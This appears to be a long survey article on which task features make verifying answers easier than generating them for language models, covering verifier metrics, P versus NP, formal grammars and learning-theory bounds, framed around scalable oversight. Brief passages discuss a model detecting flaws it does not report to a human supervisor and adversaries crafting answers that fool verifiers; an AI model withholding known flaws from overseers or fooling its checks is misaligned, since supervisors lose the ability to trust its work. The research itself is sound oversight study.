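# Task features that make checking easier than solving for language models

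## What checking and solving mean for a language model, and how the difference is measured

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, write code and prove theorems. It can also judge whether an existing answer is right. Developers routinely use this second ability to choose among many sampled answers to a problem, and to have models grade other models during training. These practices rest on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. That is true for some tasks but not others, and researchers have tried to work out which features of a task make the difference.

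The model that produces an answer is the *solver* (many papers call it the "generator"). A *verifier* receives a problem and a candidate answer and judges whether the answer is correct. It may be the solver itself, another model, or an ordinary program such as a set of tests. Some verifiers return only a verdict, while others return a score. A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer, which gives a human reader something to check. A model has a *verification advantage* on a task when it judges answers better than it produces them on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the same verdicts can show a large advantage on one measure and none on another.

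A verifier in this sense checks answers against a standard of correctness that somebody has already set. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that research on the subject compares solving with this kind of checking. Writing the standard, such as by listing every answer an exam should accept, is closer to solving. The same paper cites a software-engineering result that models were better at writing test oracles (the part of a test that specifies the expected behaviour) than at judging which oracles were correct.

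The comparison between checking and solving matters most where people can no longer redo a model's work. Training from human feedback depends on somebody being able to tell good output from bad. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting problem, known as scalable oversight, as giving models useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that must work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. Checking the answer saves no work if the supervisor has to read all the records again. If checking is easier than solving, a person with limited time, or a weaker model, has some chance of supervising a stronger one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a proposal to split a hard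 task into subtasks that people can evaluate, then combine their verdicts to judge the whole task, but finds it unclear whether this works for fuzzy research tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production as of October 2026.

Five features of a task might predict a verification advantage. The problem may have a short certificate that a fast procedure can use to confirm the answer, such as an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula. Errors may be local, so that a verifier can reject a proof after finding one bad line. The task may require little knowledge stored in the model's weights because the prompt contains everything needed to judge the answer. The answer format may make checking easier, as when the answer is a single number rather than an essay with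 many acceptable versions. Finally, the verifier may have access to ground truth through a reference answer, a grading rubric or a test to run. Any of these features can make checking easy for an ideal algorithm but still give little help to a trained model, which has to carry out the check in text using the skills it learned in training.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Researchers have used the phrase "generation-verification gap" for different things. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts these uses into three classes by what the verifier checks, how cleanly researchers can measure the outcome, and how directly they can trace the ability to particular training data.

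The factual gap is the difference between a model's ability to answer "What is the capital of France?" and its ability to answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" The first question requires the model to produce the right words from its whole vocabulary, while the second requires only a yes or a no. Correctness is easy to measure, and an experimenter can trace both abilities to specific sentences in the training data.

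The computational gap concerns problems, such as large Sudoku puzzles, where, as far as anyone knows, finding a solution takes far more steps than checking one. These problems also have a right answer to measure against. But a model's skill at them seems to draw on many scattered training examples, so nobody can trace it to particular sentences.

Measurements of the aesthetic gap are doubtful. People can recognise the quality of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it, and models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the verifier in creative domains is an approximate judgment of quality, so selecting with it raises the expected quality of the output but doesn't guarantee that any single piece is good.

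The formulas below assume that each answer is either correct or wrong, or at least has a true score. Factual and computational tasks meet that condition. For a poem, a "true positive rate" can be defined only relative to a panel of judges, so the measured gap between checking and solving reflects all their disagreements. Many real tasks also combine these classes. For example, a graduate chemistry question usually requires both recalling a fact and doing a calculation.

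### Rates, precision and verifier gain

Two rates describe an accept-or-reject verifier. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, or 1 − TNR. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, report both main rates together with their average, the balanced accuracy:

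$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR})$$

The average gives the two kinds of answer equal weight, however unequal their numbers.

Someone who plans to use the accepted answers wants to know something else: given that the verifier has accepted an answer, how likely is it to be correct? That probability is the verifier's precision, and it depends on the solver as well. Write *p* for the solver's accuracy. Then

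$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the solver's own accuracy from this and call the result verifier gain:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - p$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Since 54 of the 66 accepted answers are correct, precision is about 82%, a gain of about 22 percentage points over the solver's 60% accuracy.

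The same calculation is simpler in odds. The solver's odds of being right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Acceptance multiplies them by TPR/FPR, here 3, which gives odds of 4.5, or a probability of 82%. The gain is therefore positive exactly when the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. False acceptances also usually matter more than false rejections. In the example, accepting every correct answer instead of 90% of them would raise precision only to 83%, while accepting 10% of wrong answers instead of 30% would raise it to 93%.

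Verifier gain describes a limit: what happens if one keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact result for a finite number of samples *N*, when the system submits a random accepted answer and counts as failing if the verifier accepts none. If *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any given answer, the success rate is

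$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

In the example, *s* is 0.66. With one sample, the system succeeds 54% of the time, which is worse than using no verifier, because a rejected answer counts as a failure even when it is correct. Success rises to 72% with two samples and 81% with five. That is almost equal to the verifier's precision, which more sampling cannot exceed.

Lu and colleagues estimated these quantities for 37 models on nine datasets. Both solver and verifier reasoned in writing before giving a final answer or verdict. The researchers distinguished three cases: a model checking its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. The gains were smallest when models checked themselves. To test the measure, the researchers had the solver in each of 144 solver-verifier pairs try a problem up to ten times, stopping when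 the verifier accepted an answer. If the verifier accepted none, they kept the last attempt. The improvement matched the formula more closely at ten attempts than at three, as expected, since the formula describes the limit as attempts increase.

The formula of Lu and colleagues can overstate the gain from resampling because it pools all the answers in a dataset, whereas people resample one problem at a time. Suppose the solver with 60% accuracy solves half of its problems every time and the other half only 20% of the time. The pooled figures, including the 82% precision, stay the same. But resampling can't improve results on the easy half, and on the hard half only 43% of accepted answers are correct. Resampling each problem until an answer is accepted therefore gives 71% accuracy, a gain of 11 points instead of 22.

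Such unevenness across problems is common. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The measured solve rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Zhou and colleagues avoid pooling answers across problems. They sample 64 answers per problem, compute the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts, and then average across problems. If the verifier rejects all 64, they use the solver's own accuracy. Gains reported in different papers are therefore not always comparable.

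### Why raw accuracy misleads

Comparing how often a model's answers are right with how often its verdicts are right can easily mislead. A verifier that accepts every answer without reading it gives a correct verdict exactly when the solver is right, so its accuracy equals the solver's, 60% in the example. Someone comparing the two numbers would conclude that the model checks as well as it solves. But the verifier has filtered out nothing, so the accepted answers are still 60% correct and the gain is zero.

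| Verifier (solver accuracy 60%) | TPR | TNR | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 70% | 82% | 80% | 82% | +22 points |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 40% | 50% | undefined | undefined |

(That raw accuracy and precision both come to 82% in the first row is a coincidence of the numbers.)

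Hard tasks distort the comparison further. If the solver is right only 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects every answer is 90% accurate and appears to beat the solver by 80 points. The comparison can also understate how useful a verifier is. If a solver is right 90% of the time and a verifier accepts 80% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, the verdicts are right 81% of the time, nine points below the solver's accuracy. Yet nearly 99% of the accepted answers are correct.

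Balanced accuracy removes the first problem, since any verifier that always returns the same verdict scores 50%. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rescales it to TPR + TNR − 100, with both rates in percent, so that such a verifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Davidson and colleagues instead take the verifier's accuracy and subtract the accuracy of always giving the more likely verdict. If 10% of the candidate answers are wrong, a verifier needs more than 90% accuracy to score above 0.

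By that standard, the verifier in the last example scores minus nine points, even though it helps as a filter. Each figure is right for a different use. Davidson and colleagues consider a user who asks whether a claim is true and acts on the single verdict. That user loses whenever the model rejects a true claim. Someone who can sample another answer loses very little from such a rejection.

Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable. In VerifierBench, models write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. All 19 models in the main comparison rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. The best, GPT-6-astra, had a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. If a verifier had those rates on every problem and the solver were 60% accurate, about 95% of accepted answers would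 be correct. If the two rates were swapped, balanced accuracy would still be 81%, but only about 81% of accepted answers would be correct.

The real verifiers' rates varied from problem to problem. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. No amount of resampling would produce an accepted answer on those tasks, even if the average rates were good.

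### The generation-verification gap

Not every verifier gives a yes or a no, and not every answer is simply right or wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure that covers scores as well. Let *J(f)* be the average quality of the answers that a solver *f* produces. A verifier *g* scores each answer, and a weight function *w* turns the score into a weight. Reweighting the solver's answers in this way gives a new distribution over answers, *f[w(g)]* for short, and the generation-verification gap is the improvement in average quality:

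$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(g)]) - J(f)$$

The simplest weight function gives 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. For a single problem with right and wrong answers, the gap is then precision minus solver accuracy, which equals verifier gain. Over many problems, the gap and verifier gain can differ because the gap reweights answers within each problem instead of pooling them across problems.

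A solver that is already right 99% of the time leaves room for a gap of one point at most, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each prompt it divides the improvement by the distance between the solver's average quality and the best possible quality, and it then averages over prompts:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w(g)]) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

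Here *J<sub>x</sub>* is the average quality on prompt *x* and *U*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible quality. If the worked example described a single problem, the gap would be 22 points out of a possible 40, or a relative gap of about 0.55.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per prompt. To limit computing costs, they sampled only one verification of each answer, which makes each score noisy. They scored answers using the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct", or a written assessment ending in a binary verdict or a mark out of ten. They also compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. For the scored methods, they kept the answers above a fixed threshold, or a top fraction, and compared their accuracy with that of the full set. The gap varied a great deal between tasks. They used base models, which are trained only to predict text, to keep the effects of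 later training out of the results.

They also measured the gap before any retraining. Other work on self-improvement had fine-tuned a model on its own filtered answers and reported the change in benchmark scores. But a model can gain points that way just by learning the answer format the benchmark expects, which is unrelated to how well it judges answers.

### Choosing between answers, with and without critiques

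A third method measures how well a model chooses among its own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had a model produce several answers to a question and then pick the best one. They subtracted the average score of a randomly chosen answer from the average score of the picked one. Both averages come from the same pool of answers, so they have the same possible minimum and maximum, and comparing them is fairer than comparing two raw accuracies. With models of that time, up to GPT-4-turbo, they found no statistically significant advantage for the model's picks over random ones in 54 of 56 experiments.

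A small difference of this kind has two possible causes, though, and a little algebra separates them. Suppose the model draws two independent answers to a problem, an accept-or-reject verifier picks the one it accepts, and a coin decides ties. The verifier matters only when one answer is right and the other wrong, and the improvement over a random pick works out as

$$p(1-p)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

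For the worked example, this is 14 points, compared with 24 for a perfect verifier. The first two factors describe how mixed the solver's answers are, and the last describes how well the verifier judges them. If a model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, no verifier can improve on it. A near-zero result may therefore mean that the model judges badly, or that the answers it chose from were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Also reporting how well a perfect verifier would have done lets readers distinguish these cases.

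Saunders and colleagues used the same idea to bring critiques into the comparison. They trained each model jointly on several jobs, including answering, judging whether an answer contains flaws, and writing critiques, so that a difference between the jobs would not come from a difference in what separate models knew. They then compared three quantities:

- **G**, the generator: the average quality of a single answer.
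- **D**, the discriminator: the quality of the best of *N* answers, where the model's own judgment of flaws does the picking.
- **C**, the critic: the quality of the best of *N* answers, where the model writes a critique of each and the pick is the answer whose critique a human finds least severe.

*N* was 2 for the main results. D minus G shows whether the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones, and C minus G shows whether its critiques would let a person do so. D minus C is the most interesting for supervision because a positive value means the model can detect flaws that it does not describe to a human supervisor.

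A verifier that scores answers to different questions can do well just by detecting which questions are hard. Having it pick among answers to the same question prevents this, because the difficulty is the same for every candidate.

A human checks each critique, so C, the critic's score, benefits from some access to the truth that D lacks, and a model could find real flaws by guessing at critiques it has little confidence in. D minus C can therefore be negative even when the model notices more flaws than it can explain. The summarisation task that supplied the main results also had no ground truth beyond the labellers' judgements, and the labellers missed many flaws. They found flaws in 54% of the model's answers when working alone and in 78% when helped by model-written critiques. On synthetic tasks such as addition and logical formulas, a program could judge both the answers and the critiques,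 so the scores did not depend on labellers.

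## What complexity theory and learning theory say about checking and finding

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Its most famous open question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether solutions that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly. Much of the intuition that checking is easier than finding comes from this question.

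Both classes consist of decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for every input. P contains the problems that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if every yes has a short certificate. Formally, there must be a polynomial-time procedure *V* and a polynomial *q* such that

$$x \text{ is a yes-instance} \iff \text{some } c \text{ with } |c| \le q(|x|) \text{ gives } V(x,c)=1$$

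Every problem in P is also in NP, because *V* can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

### A formula that is quick to check

An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three terms with "or" (∨). A term is a variable or its negation (¬). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The formula below has four variables and eight clauses. The last column shows a check of the assignment *w* false, *x* false, *y* true, *z* true.

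| | Clause | True because of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w ∨ x ∨ y | y |
| 2 | ¬w ∨ y ∨ z | ¬w |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z | ¬x |
| 4 | w ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬z | ¬x |
| 5 | ¬w ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z | ¬w |
| 6 | x ∨ ¬y ∨ z | z |
| 7 | ¬w ∨ y ∨ ¬z | ¬w |
| 8 | w ∨ ¬x ∨ y | ¬x |

Each clause takes at most three look-ups, so the whole check takes at most 24. Rejecting a wrong assignment can be quicker, because one false clause is enough to show the error. For example, if *w*, *x* and *y* are true and *z* is false, clause 3 is false.

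Without an assignment to check, the obvious method is to try all 16 possible assignments, of which only the one in the table works. *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, makes the same comparison for formulas of any size: an assignment is never longer than the formula and is quick to evaluate, while the work of blind search doubles with every added variable. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, a check takes at most 1,200 look-ups, but there are about 10<sup>30</sup> assignments.

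The formula can also be solved by deduction instead of blind search. Clauses 2 and 7 make *y* true if *w* is true, and clauses 3 and 6 make *z* true if *y* is true. But *w*, *y* and *z* can't all be true under clause 5, so *w* must be false. Clauses 1 and 8 then make *y* true, which makes *z* true, and clause 4 makes *x* false. This deduction takes a few lines, but no known method stays this short on every formula. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a fast algorithm can translate any problem in NP into it. A fast method for all 3-SAT formulas would therefore prove that P equals NP. Sudoku on grids of any size is also NP-complete, though that doesn't show how well a trained model checks a grid.

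The advantage depends on the solver providing the certificate. If it returns only "satisfiable", the verifier has no assignment to evaluate and has to solve the formula itself.

### Claims without a short certificate

Adding a ninth clause, w ∨ x ∨ ¬z, leaves the formula with no solution, because it rules out the only assignment that worked. No single assignment can show this, since it is a claim about all of them. The class coNP contains the problems in which every *no* has a short certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is one of them, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. For this small formula, the deduction above is a short proof that the answer is yes. But nobody has found a proof format that guarantees short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

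Failing to find something is poor evidence that it does not exist. Aaronson makes this point in *P vs. NP for Dummies* about mathematical proofs of any length. Someone who has searched for a proof without success has no general way to tell whether none exists or the search stopped too early.

Claims that something is optimal raise the same difficulty. A delivery route of 95 km proves that a route under 100 km exists, but not that it is the shortest. For some problems, convex duality supplies the missing certificate. Suppose a workshop makes *x* chairs and *y* tables and wants to maximise a profit of 3*x* + 2*y*, with limits on wood (*x* + *y* ≤ 4) and labour (2*x* + *y* ≤ 6). Making two of each gives a profit of 10. Adding the two limits together gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10, so no plan can do better. The certificate is the pair of multipliers applied to the limits, here 1 and 1. Every linear problem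 with an optimum has such multipliers, and so do many other convex problems. They aren't guaranteed to exist when the quantities must be whole numbers, because the best bound that multipliers give may be higher than the best achievable profit.

NP-completeness is also a statement about the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm fails on some 3-SAT formulas, but it may do well on the ones people care about. Practical solvers handle many industrial formulas with thousands of variables. A puzzle from an NP-complete family may therefore be easy to solve, and then checking an answer is not much easier than finding one. Cryptography needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because typical keys must be hard to find, not just a few. The theory also describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't apply to a single question of fixed size.

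### Whether everyday tasks resemble NP problems

In December 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave "Evaluation is easier than generation" as a reason for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He called it a very general principle and applied it to alignment research. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that the intuition comes from problems in NP, which computer scientists picked out because their solutions are easy to check. Checking is easier than finding within that class almost by definition.

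Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial (it can print a word and stop), but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of training from human feedback, replied that the verifier can reject work that is too hard to check. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who receives a program whose halting depends on an unsolved problem in logic can send it back.

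Another example from the same discussion is recognising that a large number is the product of exactly two primes. This seems to require factoring the number, although multiplying two primes is easy. But whoever made the number can supply the factors as a certificate. A verifier can then check 8,633, for instance, by multiplying 89 by 97 and confirming that both are prime. To show that a program halts, the solver can supply a number of steps, and the verifier can run the program for that long. A verifier that rejects every answer without such a certificate will reject many correct answers, but it won't accept wrong ones. When the solver can try again, rejecting a correct answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one.

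This works only if the solver is free to choose another instance. Someone who needs to know whether a particular payroll program halts can't ask about a clearer program instead. The verifier must also notice when it is unsure, and Wentworth's rejoinder challenges this condition. An adversary would look for wrong answers that seem clear to the verifier, so asking again about borderline cases would not help. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's software is secure.

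Christiano accepted the last point but answered that a correct report of a security hole is usually easy to confirm, so other models can search for the holes. As evidence he cited a contest for innocent-looking C programs with hidden malicious behaviour. In the entries he had examined, laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would rarely notice counterexamples even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or settling the matter by carrying out the attack.

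Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange about claims that a flaw exists. Such a claim has a witness, and running an attack tests the claim without relying on anyone's judgment. But "this code has no flaws" has the same form as "this formula has no solution", and confirming reported flaws one at a time never establishes it. Probabilistically checkable proofs and debate between models are two attempts to give a limited verifier something to check in such cases.

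Wentworth widened the argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he closely researched most objects in his house, he would find defects he had missed and would have paid to avoid. He blames these defects on buyers' inability to check quality. One reader had the opposite impression, having mostly found good ideas behind popular products after learning more about them. Neither offered measurements, and Wentworth conceded that testing his view would be costly.

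In the discussion he also claimed that "Most real-world problems are outside of NP" and gave several examples:

- A shopper wants the fridge that best serves their own long-term values, but cannot write those values down.
- A product needs 100 workers to do their parts correctly. It fails, and one of them cannot tell whether their own part was at fault.
- A biology paper reports what a protein does during surgery. A reader can look for signs of bad statistics but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is right.
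- A contractor delivers a large piece of C code. Stating precisely what it should do may take as much work as writing it.

Another reader pointed out that the fridge case lies outside NP because nobody has stated it as a computational problem, not because of computing time. The other examples have similar gaps. The worker and the biologist's reader lack information, and the buyer of the C code lacks a specification. These gaps usually hamper the solver as well. A shop assistant who doesn't know the shopper's values can't pick the best fridge either, and the biologists had to run an experiment to get their result, just as a sceptic would have to run one to check it. So the examples show that checking can be hard or impossible, which matters to anyone delegating work, but they don't show that checking is harder than solving.

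In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike granted that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and people can sign their name more easily than they can tell whether a scribble is their signature. His narrower claim was that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. Wentworth's biology paper is a problem for this claim too, because readers cannot check an experimental paper's observations without repeating them, whereas a mathematical paper can include its full proof.

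### Generating and recognising sentences of a grammar

For formal grammars, we can state exactly how much computation it takes to generate a string and to recognize one. A formal grammar is a set of rewriting rules that defines a set of strings, such as all correctly bracketed expressions. Recognition means working out whether the rules could have produced a given string. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) surveys the computation both tasks require for increasingly powerful types of grammar. In the table, *n* is the length of the string and the grammar is fixed.

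| Type of grammar | Recognising a given string | Generating some string |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | *n* | *n* |
| Context-free | *n*<sup>3</sup> by the standard method, about *n*<sup>2.37</sup> by the best known | *n* to *n*<sup>2</sup> |
| Mildly context-sensitive | *n*<sup>6</sup> | *n*<sup>2</sup> to *n*<sup>3</sup> |
| Context-sensitive | PSPACE-complete, so probably exponential | *n*<sup>3</sup>, on a strong assumption |
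| Unrestricted | undecidable | no bound |

The figure for generating from context-sensitive grammars is too low because Peyrichou assumes that a string of *n* symbols takes at most *n* rewriting steps. Such grammars can replace symbols without lengthening the string, so a derivation can take far more steps. In the rows above that figure, recognition still takes more computation than generation for context-free and mildly context-sensitive grammars.

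Generating a sentence becomes harder than recognising one when the generator has to meet a requirement. One such requirement is to use exactly the words on a given list, in any order the grammar allows. Peyrichou cites a 1992 proof that this is NP-complete for context-free grammars, although recognising a finished sentence remains fast. Generating from a stated meaning can take just as much computation. In one method, when a word has *k* modifiers, the generator builds a version for each of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> subsets of them and discards all but one.

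Peyrichou concludes that recognition always starts from an input someone else supplied, whereas generation may be free or constrained. This distinction explains much of the dispute over Wentworth's example. Writing any program that halts is free generation, while finding a satisfying assignment for a given formula is constrained. Prompts to language models nearly always impose constraints, and a task becomes more like 3-SAT as its prompt allows fewer acceptable answers.

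### Learning from correct examples alone

All these problems come with an explicit rule for what counts as a correct answer. A language model has to learn such rules from examples, and its training text contains few labelled mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study an idealised learner in this position.

In their model, a language is any infinite set of strings, which could represent grammatical sentences or true statements. An adversary picks a target language *K* from a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string in *K* eventually appears. The learner can ask whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but not whether it belongs to *K*, because it doesn't know which candidate *K* is. It gets no examples of strings outside *K* and no feedback, but has unlimited time. To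 *identify* *K*, it must name the right candidate at every step after some finite point. To *generate* from *K*, it must output only new strings of *K* after some finite point.

Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identifying a language from examples of its strings is impossible even for some simple collections of candidate languages, and Dana Angluin characterised in 1980 the collections for which it is possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generating new strings in the language is possible for every countable collection.

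Their example uses sequences of evenly spaced integers. Some start at a particular number and go up, while others run forever in both directions. A learner that has seen 7 and 12 can safely output 17, then 22, and so on, because every candidate containing both numbers also contains those. It doesn't need to know whether the sequence has a starting point, and the adversary can prevent it from ever finding out. Suppose the examples so far fill the interval from −3 to some larger number. If the learner never guesses "all integers from −3 up", the adversary can make that the target. If it does guess this, the adversary reveals −4 and does the same with the interval from −4. The learner then keeps making wrong guesses forever, because the examples eventually cover all the integers.

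For arbitrary lists, the algorithm looks for what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. Each candidate listed before *K* that leaves out part of *K* eventually conflicts with an example, so from some point on *K* is always critical. Every critical candidate further down the list then lies inside *K*. The learner generates from the last critical candidate it has reached, so its output is valid even though it never learns which candidate is *K*.

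This is a weak form of success, because the output may come from an ever smaller part of *K*. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that a learner cannot, in general, cover all the unseen strings of the target without making errors. The number of examples needed may also be enormous. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025), a different paper with the same main title, proves that no algorithm can compute how many examples would suffice for any two given context-free grammars with infinite languages. For regular languages the number is computable, but in the worst case it grows double-exponentially with the number of candidates.

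The theorem also assumes that the learner can test any string against any candidate. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) shows that without this ability, some infinite languages have no computable generator, even when the target is the only candidate. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) constructs languages from secret seeds and a random function. Anyone with the seed can check a string with a single query, while a learner without it has to guess either the seed or a long random value. But the seed makes generating just as easy as checking, so the advantage comes from knowing the seed rather than from the task.

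### When a detector can tell that a model makes errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, add a detector to this setting. The detector receives examples from *K* and can check whether a model ever outputs a given string. After some finite point, it must always judge correctly whether *all* the model's outputs lie in *K*. Again the target comes from a numbered list, the detector can test strings against each candidate, and computing time is unlimited. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when identification is.

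One direction is straightforward because a learner that has identified *K* can test the model's outputs against it one by one. For the other direction, the learner treats each candidate language as if it were a model's output and runs the detector on it. The examples rule out candidates that leave out part of *K*, and the detector rules out those that contain all of *K* plus something else. Eventually, the first remaining candidate on the list is *K*.

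For the integer sequences, valid generation is easy but detection is impossible. A model that outputs every integer never errs if the target is "all integers", but errs infinitely often if the target is "all integers from −50 up". No one can tell which target is correct from a finite set of examples whose lowest number is −50.

The result depends on judging the model's whole output, which may be infinite. The theorem rules out certifying that a model never errs, which is a universal claim, like saying that a program has no flaws. A trivial detector can judge any single string correctly in the limit by calling it wrong until it appears among the examples. This detector would be useless in practice because it rejects every correct answer it hasn't seen.

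This obstacle disappears if the detector also sees wrong strings that are labelled as wrong. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every numbered list if the detector eventually sees every string, correctly labelled as right or wrong. The detector only has to wait for a string labelled as wrong that the model also outputs, since one such string proves that the model makes errors. The theorem does not limit how long this takes, and how many strings labelled as wrong are needed for reliable detection remains an open question.

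### A bound that ties generation errors to judging errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They consider a base model and a finite set of plausible strings, split into valid strings *V* and errors *E*. The training text contains only valid strings. To turn the model into a verifier, they accept a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. They then test this verifier on an equal mix of valid strings drawn from the training distribution and errors drawn uniformly at random. If err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of wrong verdicts ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?") and err is the share of errors in the text the model generates, then

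$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and their total probability in the training distribution.

Because the test is an equal mix, 2 err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of valid strings rejected plus the share of errors accepted. Both add to the errors the model generates. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so if the verifier accepts 10% of the errors, the model generates those errors at least 10% of the time. If the verifier also rejects 20% of valid text, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on rejected strings. When errors far outnumber valid strings, little of that probability can fall on valid strings, so nearly all of it goes to errors as well. The model therefore generates errors at least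 30% of the time, minus the two correction terms.

For birthdays the first correction is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is also small after ordinary pretraining, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's fit to its training text. Later training can increase δ. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model is badly calibrated.

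When facts follow no pattern, the model cannot learn to judge the ones it has not seen. The paper extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to show that the error rate is then at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The bound is approximate partly because of a sampling term, which is 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million.

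The inequality does not show that a model can filter its own answers. It applies to a verifier that judges random errors, whereas verifier gain depends on rejecting the errors the model tends to make. A random wrong date is easier to reject than a wrong date to which the model gives a high probability, because that same probability makes the model accept the date as a verifier.

The theorems differ mainly in who chooses the strings and how much data the learner has. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can restrict its output to a safe part of the language and use as many examples as it needs. The base model in Kalai and colleagues' bound has a finite sample and must match the full distribution of its training text, including facts that appear in the sample once or never. Karbasi and colleagues' detector can also use as many examples as it needs, but it has to judge a set of outputs that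 someone else chose. Kalai and colleagues' bound is the closest of the three to ordinary use, because a model asked for a particular person's birthday can't substitute a fact it has learned better.

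## Short certificates: when a trained model can use them

A certificate helps a trained model only if the model knows the checking procedure, applies it to the whole input, and doesn't solve the problem again instead. An ordinary program that checks 3-SAT assignments meets all three conditions by design. A language model can fail any of them, and some failures do more damage than others.

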